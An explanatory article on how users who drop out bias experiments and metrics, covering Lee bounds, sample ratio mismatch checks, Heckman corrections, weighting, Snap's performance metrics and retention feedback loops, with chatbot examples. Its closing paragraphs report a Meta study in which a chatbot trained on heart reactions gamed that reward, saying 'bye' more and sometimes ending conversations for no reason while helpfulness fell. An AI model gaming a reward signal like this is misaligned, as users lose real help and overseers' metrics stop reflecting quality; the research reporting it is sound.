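Semenova found evidence that the original assumption, monotonicity, fails in Job Corps. Between weeks 60 and 89, the programme lowered employment on average but raised it among people who had recently received welfare benefits. Between weeks 153 and 186, it raised employment on average but lowered it among people arrested in the year before they applied. Semenova wrote in the 2021 version of the paper that monotonicity fails, but in the later abstract that it is "unlikely to hold". Blanco and colleagues dealt with the same concern by leaving out Hispanic applicants, for whom earlier studies had estimated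 a negative effect on employment, so their results apply to a narrower population.

At week 90, when Semenova allowed the direction to vary but used no traits to narrow the bounds, the interval was −2.7% to 11.1%. Lee's very narrow interval at that date therefore depended on monotonicity. Semenova then used machine learning to select predictors from 5,177 recorded characteristics and obtained bounds of 4.0% and 4.6%. These are close to Lee's bounds, but they are narrow because the selected traits predict employment and wages well. The result is statistically significant only if we assume that few traits matter.

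A second application is closer to a satisfaction survey. In 2008, Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. A year later, researchers sent a questionnaire to 58,405 people, and about half replied. Ordinary Lee bounds couldn't show whether insurance had improved any of the seven health measures. Semenova's bounds, which used many more traits, indicated an improvement in all of them. For days in good health, the lower bound was about one extra day, but its standard error was 0.58, so chance could account for it.

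An AI company could use people's past behaviour to narrow its bounds in the same way, but two users with identical histories may still respond to a change in opposite directions. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) addresses this by allowing a limited share of people to break monotonicity, which is useful when recorded traits predict little but the exceptions are probably few. *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* uses random forests, which average many decision trees, both to narrow the bounds and to relax monotonicity.

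### When people can leave for different places

All these methods divide people into those with an outcome and those without. Kroft, Mourifié and Vayalinkal (2024), in *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds With Multilayered Sample Selection*, point out that this can hide a second kind of selection. Job Corps affected which firms people worked for as well as whether they had a job. Participants were more likely to work for firms that offered benefits such as health insurance and paid holidays, and those firms also paid more. A person who would have worked with or without the training might earn more because it made them more productive, or because it helped them move to a better-paying firm.

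Kroft and colleagues show that Lee's bounds cover the sum of these two effects. Their own estimate of Lee's week-90 interval is 4.7% to 4.8%, but their bounds on the effect within the same type of firm include zero, even when further assumptions make those bounds narrow. The whole gain could therefore have come from people moving to better employers. They also found 42 papers in five leading economics journals that used Lee bounds, including seven in which people could end up in several states that the researchers merged into two.

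Users who leave a chatbot may likewise move to one of several rivals. Suppose a company measures how often people get correct answers from any AI product. Under the old version, 100 people get correct answers from its chatbot 60% of the time. The new version answers correctly only 58% of the time, and 30 of them move to a rival that is right 75% of the time. The average rises to 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 75 = 63.1%. Everyone still uses some AI product, so Lee's method trims nobody and gives a gain of 3.1 percentage points. This is the correct average effect on these people, but it combines a loss of 1.4 points from the worse chatbot with a gain of 4.5 points from switching.

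To separate the two, the company would have to know where people went, and card records can show this only for paid subscriptions. Even with complete records, a user who switches only because of the new version is never observed under both versions of the company's chatbot, so the company could usually still give only an interval for the effect within the same product.

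## Detecting and correcting for the people who are missing

Before correcting an average, a company needs to know whether the two product versions left different people in it. The first check is to count the users in each arm. If the company assigned users at random with equal probability, each arm should hold about half of them. Experimenters call a split too uneven to be due to chance a *sample ratio mismatch*, which *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* describes as one of the most useful signs of faulty data.

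A chi-square test determines whether chance could explain the split. For each arm, the analyst takes the difference between the observed and expected number of users, squares it and divides by the expected number, then adds the results:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With 502,000 users in one arm and 498,000 in the other, χ² is 16, and random assignment with equal odds would produce a split this uneven less than once in 10,000 experiments. With 5,020 and 4,980 users, the ratio is the same but χ² is 0.16, and chance could easily produce the difference. According to Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, the company doesn't show a team its results until the experiment passes this test at a probability threshold of 0.0005.

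The article gives an example from MSN, where a team increased the number of cards in a rotating carousel from 12 to 16. The team expected more engagement but measured less, and the group shown 16 cards had fewer users than it should have. The missing users were the ones who had responded most strongly to the change. They had clicked on the longer carousel so much that filtering software misclassified them as bots and deleted them. Once the team fixed the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the result became a large increase in engagement.

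Microsoft found mismatches in about 6% of its tests. At LinkedIn, they used to affect about 10% of tests that analysed only users who met some condition. The chi-square test is valid only if the team runs it once, so a team that repeats it every morning will get too many false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) describes a test that stays valid when repeated.

### Checking a single metric

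A user who enters an experiment and leaves a week later still counts in that test. In the first chatbot example, both arms have 100 assigned users, so the counts match even though 20 people leave one arm and 50 leave the other. A second check compares the share of each arm's users who have any value for the metric. If those shares are p₁ and p₀, the arms contain n₁ and n₀ users, and p is the share in both arms combined, the test statistic is

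z = (p₁ − p₀) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)]

A value beyond about 3.3 in either direction would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

The same idea works for events. In the earlier MSN test of links that opened in a new tab, the warning sign was the drop in page loads. Dmitriev and colleagues call this a *metric sample ratio mismatch* and advise experimenters to divide the metric into parts until they find one that the change did not affect. In the MSN test, experimenters could separate the quick reloads caused by the back button from all other page loads, then compare loading times for the rest.

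Another of their cases comes from a test of a ranking algorithm on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Sessions per user rose both among people who saw a "deeplink", an extra link under a search result, and among people who didn't, but there was no significant change across all users. The new algorithm had moved some people from the first group to the second. They were less active than the rest of the first group and more active than the rest of the second, so their move raised both averages. A check exposed the problem by showing that the share of users in each group differed between the arms.

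Records can also go missing for users who stay. Skype tested a new way of delivering notifications to iPhones and found unexpected changes in the share of calls that connected. The new method kept the app awake for a few seconds longer, which gave phones more time to send stored records. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend comparing the records received from phones with the company's server records to measure how many are lost.

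*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes automated checks at LinkedIn for experiments that change who enters another experiment. Because a statistical test can flag trivial differences in very large experiments, the checks also consider the size of the difference, measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. In one case, 96% of the control group of a notification experiment never entered a second notification experiment, compared with 79% of the treatment group, and V was 0.262. Members who did enter the second experiment were evenly split between its versions, so counting the users in each version would not have revealed the problem.

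Sometimes a company can avoid the problem by choosing more carefully whom to analyse. *E-TRIALS* (2025) describes a platform for experiments in online learning where students can press a "Get Help" button. Students can't know which kind of help they will receive until they first press it, so the version they are assigned can't affect whether they press it, and researchers can leave out those who never do. Microsoft similarly says that a test of a new coupon field on a checkout page should include everyone who visited the page, rather than everyone who saw the field, because nobody in the control arm could see it. For a chatbot, the safe rule is to count people from the moment their experience could first differ between versions, and to keep counting them afterwards.

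### When the counts match

A failed check is good evidence that the version changed who was counted. Departures and arrivals can cancel out, though, so passing the check isn't evidence that the same users were counted.

Checking groups of users separately can reveal some of these cases, such as the earlier one of programmers and fact-seekers, where retention was equal overall but not within either group. Microsoft's diagnostic tool runs the test on every recorded segment and marks the ones that fail, but it can't reveal departures and arrivals that cancel out within a segment. None of these checks can detect people who leave after the experiment ends.

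A small experiment can also pass a check for unequal dropout because it has too few users to detect a difference. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) reports a trial of software that recommends quiz questions. Among the 713 people who registered, 53.1% of the treatment group and 54.9% of the control group started at least one question. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.652), but with so few people, the treatment group's true rate could be anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower than the control group's to 5.5 points higher. Measuring improvement required answers from both an early and a late period, which only 23 treated users and 29 control users had. Among those 52 people, the treatment group improved by 0.062 more than the control group (95% interval 0.005 to 0.119). The paper acknowledges that correctness is undefined for people who didn't answer, so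 the trial can't give an effect for everyone without assumptions about who was missing.

### Heckman's correction

In *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), James Heckman proposed a way to correct for selection that depends on unrecorded traits. He treated the bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression and showed how to estimate that variable.

The model has two equations. The outcome equation describes how much a person would use the product if they stayed, and the selection equation describes whether they stay:

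Y = a + bZ + cX + e

S = 1 if g + hZ + kX + mR + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

Z is the version, as before. X is what the company knew about the person before the test, and R is something that affects staying but not use. The terms e and u contain everything the company hasn't recorded. Heckman's standard model assumes that e and u are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The standard deviation of e is σ, and that of u is set to 1.

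The company wants to know b, the effect of the new version on use. But it sees Y only for people who stayed, and their average is

E[Y | Z, X, R, S = 1] = a + bZ + cX + ρσλ(q), where λ(q) = φ(q) / Φ(q)

Here q is g + hZ + kX + mR, φ(q) is the height of the standard bell curve at q, and Φ(q) is the share of people with those values who stay. The last term is the correction. λ grows as fewer people stay, from 0.35 when 80% stay to 0.80 when 50% stay. If people who would use the chatbot more are also more likely to stay, ρ is positive, and leaving out the correction makes the new version look better by about 0.45 × ρσ minutes.

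The company first fits the selection equation to all assigned users and calculates λ for each person who stayed. It then runs a regression of use among those people, with λ as an extra variable.

The effect of λ is hard to separate from the effects of Z and X. Without R, λ depends only on variables already in the outcome equation. The regression can then separate the effects only because λ is a nonlinear function of those variables, and the shape of that function comes from the bell-curve assumption. With R, the company can compare people with the same version and history who had different chances of staying.

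A random reminder could serve as R. Suppose the company in the first chatbot example emails a reminder to a random half of the new arm, and the email raises retention from 50% to 60% by keeping casual users who spend 9 minutes a day on the chatbot. Average daily use among those who remain falls from 28.2 minutes to 25.0, and λ falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Dividing the fall in average use by the fall in λ gives about 21 minutes for ρσ. If ρσ is the same in both arms, selection accounts for 9.3 minutes of the difference between the versions. Subtracting that from the metric's 5.7-minute rise gives an estimated loss of 3.6 minutes.

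The estimate has the right sign but is too large. If everyone had stayed, the new version would have reduced usage by 3 minutes for heavy users and 1 minute for casual users, an average of 1.4. The model overcorrects because usage in the example clusters around 60 minutes and around 10, not in a bell curve. The reminder must also affect usage only by keeping people from leaving. An email that suggested new things to ask the chatbot would not meet this condition, because it might increase usage among people who would have stayed anyway.

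### Reminders and payments in a Norwegian survey

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested such corrections on a survey for which they knew the true answers. Norway's statistics office asked a random sample of adults how the Covid-19 lockdown of March 2020 had affected their work, and offered some of them, chosen at random, a chance to win a prepaid card for taking part. The researchers could link everyone in the sample, including people who did not respond, to official records of jobs and earnings.

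About 65% of participants had been employed before the lockdown, compared with 57% of the whole population. With the random payments as R, the Heckman model estimated 83%, further from the truth than the uncorrected figure. The payments had raised participation from 46% to 52%, mostly by attracting people with stronger ties to work, so the model treated people who still refused as even more likely to have had jobs.

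Reminders had the opposite effect, bringing in people with weaker ties to work than those who responded earlier. Dutz and colleagues conclude that some non-participants saw the invitation and didn't think it worth their time, while others never saw it. A model with a single scale of reluctance can't represent both groups. Their model that used payments and reminders together produced estimates closer to the truth.

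Users who leave a chatbot could differ in the same way. Free credits might bring back heavy users who had reached a limit, while a reminder might bring back casual users who had forgotten about the product. A correction based on only one group could be wrong for the other.

Random payments are a more dependable way to detect bias. Because chance determines who gets which offer, the groups should give the same answers on average unless participation is related to the answers or the payment changes what people report. In the Norwegian survey, 7.5% of participants offered no payment had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered the higher amount. Dutz and colleagues checked answers against official records and found no sign that payments had made people answer differently. An AI company could run the same test on a satisfaction survey without knowing anything about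 the people who ignore it.

The higher offer raised the response rate, but contrary to common advice, this made the sample less representative. Participants with the higher offer had earned 30% more than the population before the lockdown, while those without an offer had earned 18% more.

*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs, 2026) adapts a selection model to survey answers on an ordered scale and applies it to a US election study in which only 33% of people responded in person and 38% online. When few people respond, the results depend more on the assumed distribution of the data, and a record such as the number of call attempts can help. The correction was much larger for life satisfaction than for another question in the same survey, so a company couldn't safely apply one question's correction to another.

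### Weighting, matching and imputation

Most corrections avoid modelling unrecorded traits by assuming that data are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded traits, those with and without data have the same distribution of outcomes. People can still leave for systematic reasons, as long as the company has recorded the traits that connect leaving with the outcome. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) adds an *overlap* condition, which requires every kind of person to have some chance of staying. This condition would fail if a new message limit drove away every heavy user, because no remaining user could represent them.

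*Weighting* counts each remaining person more heavily if people like them were likely to leave. *Matching* compares remaining users in one arm with similar remaining users in the other. *Imputation* fills in each missing value using data from similar people who stayed. The three methods can produce different valid answers from the same data.

In the chatbot example, suppose the company groups users by how much they used the chatbot before the test, and all the never-stayers were casual users.

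| | Heavy users | Casual users |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to each arm | 20 | 80 |
| Remaining under the old version | 20 | 60 |
| Remaining under the new version | 20 | 30 |
| Minutes a day, old version | 60 | 10 |
| Minutes a day, new version | 57 | 9 |

To represent all 80 casual users, the company gives each remaining one a weight of 80/60 under the old version and 80/30 under the new one. The result is a fall of 1.4 minutes, the same as in the earlier calculation that filled in (imputed) leavers' minutes. This is the effect the new version would have had on all assigned users if they had all stayed.

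To match the two groups, the company gives each of the 60 casual users under the old version a weight of one half, so that they count as 30 people, the number of casual users who remain under the new version. The old version's average becomes 30 minutes, compared with 28.2 for the new one, a fall of 1.8 minutes. Because the new version keeps nobody who would have left under the old one, this fall is the effect on always-stayers.

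Both figures average the same two effects, −3 minutes for heavy users and −1 for casual ones. Heavy users are 20% of everyone assigned but 40% of always-stayers, so they get more weight in the second figure. Actual use fell by 3.9 minutes per assigned user, which neither figure measures.

These corrections fail if the recorded traits are too coarse. In the earlier variation, where the casual users who left had used the chatbot less than those who stayed, the casual average rises by 2 minutes even though no casual user spends more time. Weighting then gives an overall gain of 1.0 minute and matching gives no change, but the true effect on always-stayers is still −1.8 minutes. The company could have avoided the mistake by separating the lighter casual users from the rest.

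AI surveys have begun to use such weights. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) weights its respondents to resemble everyone the researchers contacted, using field, publications, citations, career length and earlier engagement with AI. The researchers made a separate estimate of the chance of responding for each field, because the reasons for responding might differ between fields. This is sensible, but the weighting still requires respondents and non-respondents who match on these characteristics to have similar experiences of AI.

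Weighting survey responses by more traits doesn't necessarily reduce bias. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) describes a hypothetical workforce in which satisfaction and engagement are unrelated, engaged people answer surveys, and both traits help people become supervisors. The raw survey is roughly accurate, because satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to answer. But dissatisfied supervisors probably got the job by being unusually engaged, so they are more likely to answer than satisfied supervisors. Weighting by supervisor status can therefore introduce bias. Weighting chatbot users by whether they have a paid subscription could cause the same problem, since people may subscribe either because they like the product or because they need it for work.

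In the Norwegian survey, weighting by age, gender, immigration status and schooling often made the estimates worse. Among people offered the higher payment, the survey overstated job losses by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and 4.6 points afterwards. Dutz and colleagues also tried machine learning and imputation, but still found substantial bias. By contrast, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* reports that recorded traits were enough to correct for unequal departures from a social media platform. That conclusion is harder to verify because the study had no outside record of the people who left.

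### How the corrections worked at Snap

*How to Measure Your App* is an unusually detailed industrial test of these methods. Its authors, Xie, Xu, Chow and Shi, worked at Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat. They studied performance metrics such as how long the app takes to open, which is undefined for anyone who never opens it.

Snap's usual metrics pooled every event, such as each app opening, which gives heavy users more weight, as averages per conversation do. The researchers first compared these metrics with ones that summarise each user's events and then average across users. Across 8,338 metrics from 152 experiments, the two methods disagreed on statistical significance or the direction of the effect about 10% of the time.

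In one experiment, a change benefited only people with better phones. Heavy users tended to have these phones, but most users had cheaper ones. The effect was significant when the researchers pooled events (p = 0.007) but not when they weighted users equally (p = 0.432). A team that relied on pooled events could have launched a change that did nothing for most people.

Many of the disagreements behind the 10% figure could be noise. Only 13 metrics were significant in opposite directions, and most of the other disagreements were between a significant result and an insignificant one. With a 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 417 of the 8,338 metrics significant under each method. The study found 485 with pooled events and 527 with users weighted equally.

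The researchers then checked whether each version changed which users had a value for a metric. They tested 11 performance metrics in 61 experiments that had significantly altered how many days people used Snapchat. In more than 20% of those experiments, most of the metrics failed this check. The rate is probably lower among Snap's experiments in general, because the researchers chose experiments that changed how often people used the app.

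To correct the metrics, the researchers grouped users by version, phone model and whether their activity in the week before the experiment was above or below average. One method, imputation, replaced each missing value with a random value from someone in the same group. The other, matching, weighted the control group's users to resemble the treatment group's. Both methods worked well in simulations with data from 3 million users, but the researchers had generated the missing values to fit the methods' assumption.

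A better test came from four real experiments in which the change shouldn't have affected the metric, so any significant difference would be a false positive.

| Experiment | Users with a value, treatment / control | Uncorrected difference | After imputation | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of notifications | 67.79% / 68.24% | −2.11 (p = 0.03) | 0.70 (p = 0.428) | −0.11 (p = 0.912) |
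| 2. Choice of notifications | 54.25% / 54.35% | 1.87 (p = 0.022) | 0.94 (p = 0.167) | 0.26 (p = 0.748) |
| 3. Change not described | 85.24% / 85.05% | −0.77 (p = 0.594) | −0.30 (p = 0.825) | −0.31 (p = 0.828) |
| 4. Chat notifications | 89.32% / 89.39% | 2.32 (p < 0.001) | 1.89 (p < 0.001) | 1.53 (p = 0.001) |

Both methods removed the false positives in the first two experiments and introduced none in the third. In the fourth, the difference remained significant. The paper says that both methods reduced it by more than 20%, but the reductions calculated from its figures are 19% for imputation and 34% for matching.

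This is weaker support than it first appears. The two false positives that disappeared were close to the 5% threshold, and a company that tests hundreds of metrics per experiment will see many such results by chance. The only strong false positive remained, and it had the smallest difference in who was counted, 0.07 percentage points. Perhaps the notifications brought some people in and put others off, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, or the change did affect performance. Cramér's V for that difference is about 0.001, so a check that ignored small differences would have missed it.

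Snap's researchers also tried Heckman's model, but without a variable that affected whether users stayed and not the outcome. They attribute its poor performance to the bell-curve assumption, and versions that relax the assumption were too slow for experiments with tens of millions of users. Snap may already have had a suitable variable, because random changes to notifications affected who opened the app and, according to the teams that designed them, shouldn't have affected how fast it ran. Even so, the Norwegian results are a reason for caution, because random payments didn't make the model work well there.

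The researchers also rejected Lee's bounds and Horowitz and Manski's bounds as either too wide to be useful or dependent on assumptions too restrictive for industry. The first complaint is understandable for delays, where a few extremely slow phones can greatly affect an average. The second is less persuasive as a reason to prefer imputation, which assumes that data are missing at random. That is also a strong assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify it. They recommend checking imputation and matching against each other, but both methods rely on this assumption and could be wrong in the same direction.

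### Scoring silent users with a language model

A newer approach is to estimate the missing outcome from what people wrote. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer support sessions at a consumer-goods company, of which customers rated only 537. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to estimate customer satisfaction in every session on a five-point scale. Sessions with a customer rating averaged 3.62, compared with 2.91 for all sessions.

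This uses much more information about each person than a phone model or an activity level. The model's scores correlated at 0.65 with customers' own ratings, but the two differed by at least two points in 83 sessions, about a fifth of those compared. Leaving out all those sessions raises the correlation to 0.914, though Hong and Potteiger note that the model hasn't been shown to recognise such sessions by itself. Both work at Dimension Labs, whose software produced the scores.

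The method still assumes that customers who don't give ratings express dissatisfaction in the same way as those who do. Hong and Potteiger could compare the model's scores only with the ratings they had. If silent customers are terser or more polite when they are unhappy, the model could misjudge them and the comparison wouldn't show it. An AI company already has a transcript of every conversation, so it could use this method to score users who ignore its surveys, but it would have no new transcripts to score once someone has left.

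## How the bias grows over time and through retraining

An average leaves out different people depending on when the company measures it. A test that lasts a few days misses people who rarely open the product, while a year-long test misses people who have given up on it. If the company uses the results, or the data behind them, to build the next version, an error in one test can affect who is still using the product when the next test runs.

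### Short tests and frequent users

An experiment usually includes people only once they have used the product during the test, so frequent users enter sooner. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a website with 100 heavy users, who visit every day, and 100 light users, who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users and about 50 light ones, so heavy users make up about two thirds of the test but only half of the website's users.

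If a person uses the product on any given day with probability p, the chance that they appear in a test of k days is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Someone who opens a chatbot about once a month has a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 61% chance of appearing in a four-week test.

This makes the average effect per user look too large. People who stay away during the test add nothing to the total effect, but they belong in the denominator if the company wants an average over all its users. Wang and colleagues show that the estimate exceeds the true effect Δ by about

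Δ × f(0) / k

where f(0) measures how common extremely light users are. Doubling the length of the test therefore only halves the bias. If users' daily probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(0) is 1 and a two-week test overstates the effect by about 7%.

Because the bias shrinks predictably, the company can estimate and subtract it. Let h(k) be the estimate from k days. If its bias is b/k, then k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1) equals the true effect, because the two bias terms cancel. To calculate h(k − 1), the analyst leaves out each day in turn and averages the results. In 100 simulated two-week tests with a true effect of 0.333, this reduced the average bias from 0.022 to about −0.002. When the simulated effect also wore off as people got used to the change, the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013.

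The correction assumes the new version doesn't change how often people visit. Wang and colleagues say this holds for most experiments in their experience, and they suggest checking it by comparing average active days in the two arms. The method can therefore correct for people who haven't visited yet, but not for people who stopped visiting because of the new version.

### Long tests and survivors

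A longer test includes more of the light users but also gives people more time to leave. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016), in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, warn that survivorship bias can account for more of a long test's result than the change being tested. They also discuss the instability of cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser. Someone who deletes a cookie appears to have left, and on their next visit appears to be a new user.

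Short tests can't simply replace long ones, because early results may point the wrong way. The same paper gives the example of a search engine that starts returning worse results. People have to search more, so the number of searches rises at first, but over time more of them abandon the search engine.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar case at Huawei in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*. In their scenario, a streaming service adds an advertisement between streams. People click on it at first and then learn to ignore it, while some get annoyed and leave. The researchers took 14 days of real click data from 41,768 users who had all received the same version. They then added a temporary rise in clicks to the treatment arm and gradually removed users from it, at a rate that meant it would eventually lose about a fifth of them.

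A standard comparison over the first week gave an effect of +0.32. The predicted long-term effect per active user was 0.02, or almost nothing. Neither figure would have stopped the company from launching the advertisement. The researchers also estimated the *expected remaining lifetime value*:

E[Σ m(t) × S(t)]

Here m(t) is a person's clicks on day t, S(t) is 1 until the person leaves and 0 afterwards, and the sum runs over all future days. This is a whole-group average extended over time, and the advertisement reduced it by 0.70.

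The researchers built the departures into the data, so the simulation shows that this measure can detect such harm, but not how often the harm occurs. The measure also depends on fitting curves to a short test and extrapolating them. In separate simulations with more varied conditions, its average error was 0.66, nearly as large as the loss in this example.

### Testing on the users the old version kept

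A test can mislead even if no users leave while it runs, because the old version has already influenced which users are there to take part. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) uses a mathematical model of user arrivals and departures to show how this can happen.

Suppose 1,000 people join a service in each period. The existing algorithm gives half of them good recommendations, with a quality of 0.75, and the other half poor ones, with a quality of 0.25. Half of each segment is patient and half impatient. A person's chance of leaving in a period is

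(1 − q)(1 − e)

where q is the quality of their recommendations and e is their patience, either 0.75 or 0.25. A patient person with good recommendations has a 1 in 16 chance of leaving, and an impatient person with poor ones has a 9 in 16 chance.

Eventually, as many people of each type leave as join. The number of users of each type then equals the number arriving divided by their chance of leaving. That is 250 ÷ (1/16) = 4,000 for the type most likely to stay and 250 ÷ (9/16) = about 444 for the type least likely to stay. The well-served segment makes up half of all arrivals but 75% of users.

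A new algorithm makes recommendations much better for the poorly served segment and slightly worse for the other. The table follows from Ma's equations.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, during the test | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality for the well-served segment | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Quality for the poorly served segment | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Well-served segment's share of users | 75% | 75% | 65% |
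| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Users who leave per period | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
| Total users | 7,111 | 7,111 | 6,862 |

In the test, quality is higher and fewer users leave, so the company would launch the new algorithm. In the long run, average quality falls below its starting level and the service has 3.5% fewer users. Quality within each segment is the same in the last two columns, so the later fall in the average comes entirely from a change in the mix of users.

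Random assignment worked, and the test correctly measured what the new algorithm does for the users the old one had kept, but those aren't the users the new one would keep. After the launch, the poorly served segment grows quickly because its members come and go quickly, while the well-served segment shrinks slowly but for much longer. If the company gives everyone the new algorithm, the total number of users rises for two periods and doesn't drop below its original level until the seventh. Ma points out that if a period is a month, as with a monthly subscription, even a six-month test could show a gain.

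Testing only newcomers wouldn't reveal the problem much sooner. In this example, more newcomers remain under the new algorithm than under the old one for the first eight periods, and fewer remain from the ninth on.

Whether the new algorithm is worse depends on which users are counted. Ma judges it by the number of users, but long-run average quality counts only current users. If everyone who joins counts equally, average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.57. People in the poorly served segment stay for 4.7 periods on average instead of 3.6, while people in the well-served segment stay for 9.0 instead of 10.7. The company ends up with fewer users, but half of the people who join get better recommendations.

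Ma's model is deliberately simple. It assumes that arrivals never change and that people who leave never return, and Ma doesn't fit it to data. The reversal, in which both test metrics improve while the long-run ones get worse, occurs only if the percentage gain for the poorly served segment is more than nine times the percentage loss for the other segment. In this example, the gain is 75% and the loss is 6.25%. The model shows that a sound experiment can give the wrong forecast, but it doesn't show that this is common.

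### When the next model learns from those who stay

In Ma's model, the company launches an algorithm and doesn't change it. But many companies retrain their models on data from current users, which can make the problem grow. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with minority accents. Speakers with those accents are more likely to give up on it and stop supplying data, so the next model may recognise their speech even less well.

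They describe the loop with two equations:

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

αₖ(t) = λₖ(t) / Σ λⱼ(t)

In round t, λₖ is the number of users from group k and Rₖ is their average error. The function ν gives the share of users who stay at a given level of error, bₖ is the number of newcomers to the group, and αₖ is the group's share of all users. In each round, the company trains the model to minimize the average error over current users, Σ αₖRₖ. A group that has shrunk counts for less in that average, so training puts less weight on reducing its error.

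A small example shows how unstable this can be. A model outputs a single number, θ. One group of users wants −1 and the other wants +1. Each user's error is the squared distance between θ and the number they want, and a share e^(−error) of each group stays each round. If the groups are the same size, the best output is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1, so about 37% of each group stays.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this balance can't last. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the model moves towards it, and more of that group stays. Near the balance, each round multiplies the gap between the groups by 3/e (about 1.10), so it doubles about every seven rounds. Eventually the model fits one group exactly. The other group then has an error of 4, and less than 2% of it stays each round.

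The company's own metric improves throughout, even as the average error rises for the people who try the product. In this example, the average error is 1 − θ² over current users and 1 + θ² over everyone who arrives. As θ moves from 0 towards either group, the error falls from 1 to 0 for current users and rises from 1 to 2 for everyone who arrives.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier with two groups that began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Chance differences alone unbalanced the groups, and in most runs accuracy for one group dropped rapidly after about 300 rounds.

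Their only experiment with real people tested a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained versions of it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, mixed in different proportions. A thousand online workers each copied out ten tweets in one dialect with the program's help, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate later rounds. Nobody left a product, and workers typed tweets they had been given, so the study is stronger evidence for the link between poor service and willingness to stay than for the full loop.

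It also tested a remedy, *distributionally robust optimisation*. The model ignores errors below a threshold η and minimises the average of (error − η)² for the rest, so it concentrates on the people it serves worst without knowing which group they belong to. In the simulation, this raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 70% to 85%. However, the method can only give more weight to people still in the data, and it can mistake an attacker's false data for a badly served minority.

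More recent papers vary the assumptions about how people come and go. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), groups that get accurate predictions grow because satisfied users invite their friends. *Stay or Stray* (2026) assumes that people tolerate occasional bad recommendations and react only when quality stays low. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) finds that a platform can start with two groups of nearly equal size and lose almost all of one, because people who aren't shown recommendations leave. People's reasons for staying also depend on the product. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) contrasts speaker verification, where users stay if the system classifies them correctly, with loans, where they stay if they are approved.

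The loop is weaker if a model can serve one group without serving another worse. The two-group example is unstable because one number has to suit everybody, whereas a language model can answer a programmer and a poet differently. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) makes this point mathematically for an idealised language model, which learns a separate distribution of next words for each context (the preceding text). A context can therefore become rarer without changing what the model learns about it, as long as it doesn't disappear.

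This is a good reason to doubt that a product must serve a group worse just because the group has shrunk. But it applies only if the context distinguishes the people who left from those who stayed. If both groups type the same question and want different answers, the training data for that question will increasingly reflect the people who stayed. Corrections that assume data are missing at random have the same weakness.

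### Training on the feedback people choose to give

Companies also train chatbots on ratings, which most users never give. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in which dissatisfied users were up to 30 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones. The raw average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they supplied rough information about response rates. Without it, their statistical models were still off by 22 to 33 points.

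Thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts can't show how many conversations went well without outside information. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 6 thumbs-up and 14 thumbs-down. That would happen if 300 conversations went well and 2% of users left a rating, whether or not their conversation went well. It would also happen if 800 went well, and 0.75% of satisfied users and 7% of dissatisfied users left a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can get the information it needs from the feedback itself, but the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up depends on both quality and who responds.

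*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would receive a heart (a Love reaction), and used its predictions as one of the rewards for training a chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Meta treated all the others as negative examples in the training data, so a correct answer that someone read without reacting counted the same as an answer that made someone leave.

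In an A/B test, the version trained hardest on this reward received 28% more hearts per message, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A milder version received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Because people often gave hearts when saying goodbye, training raised the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason.

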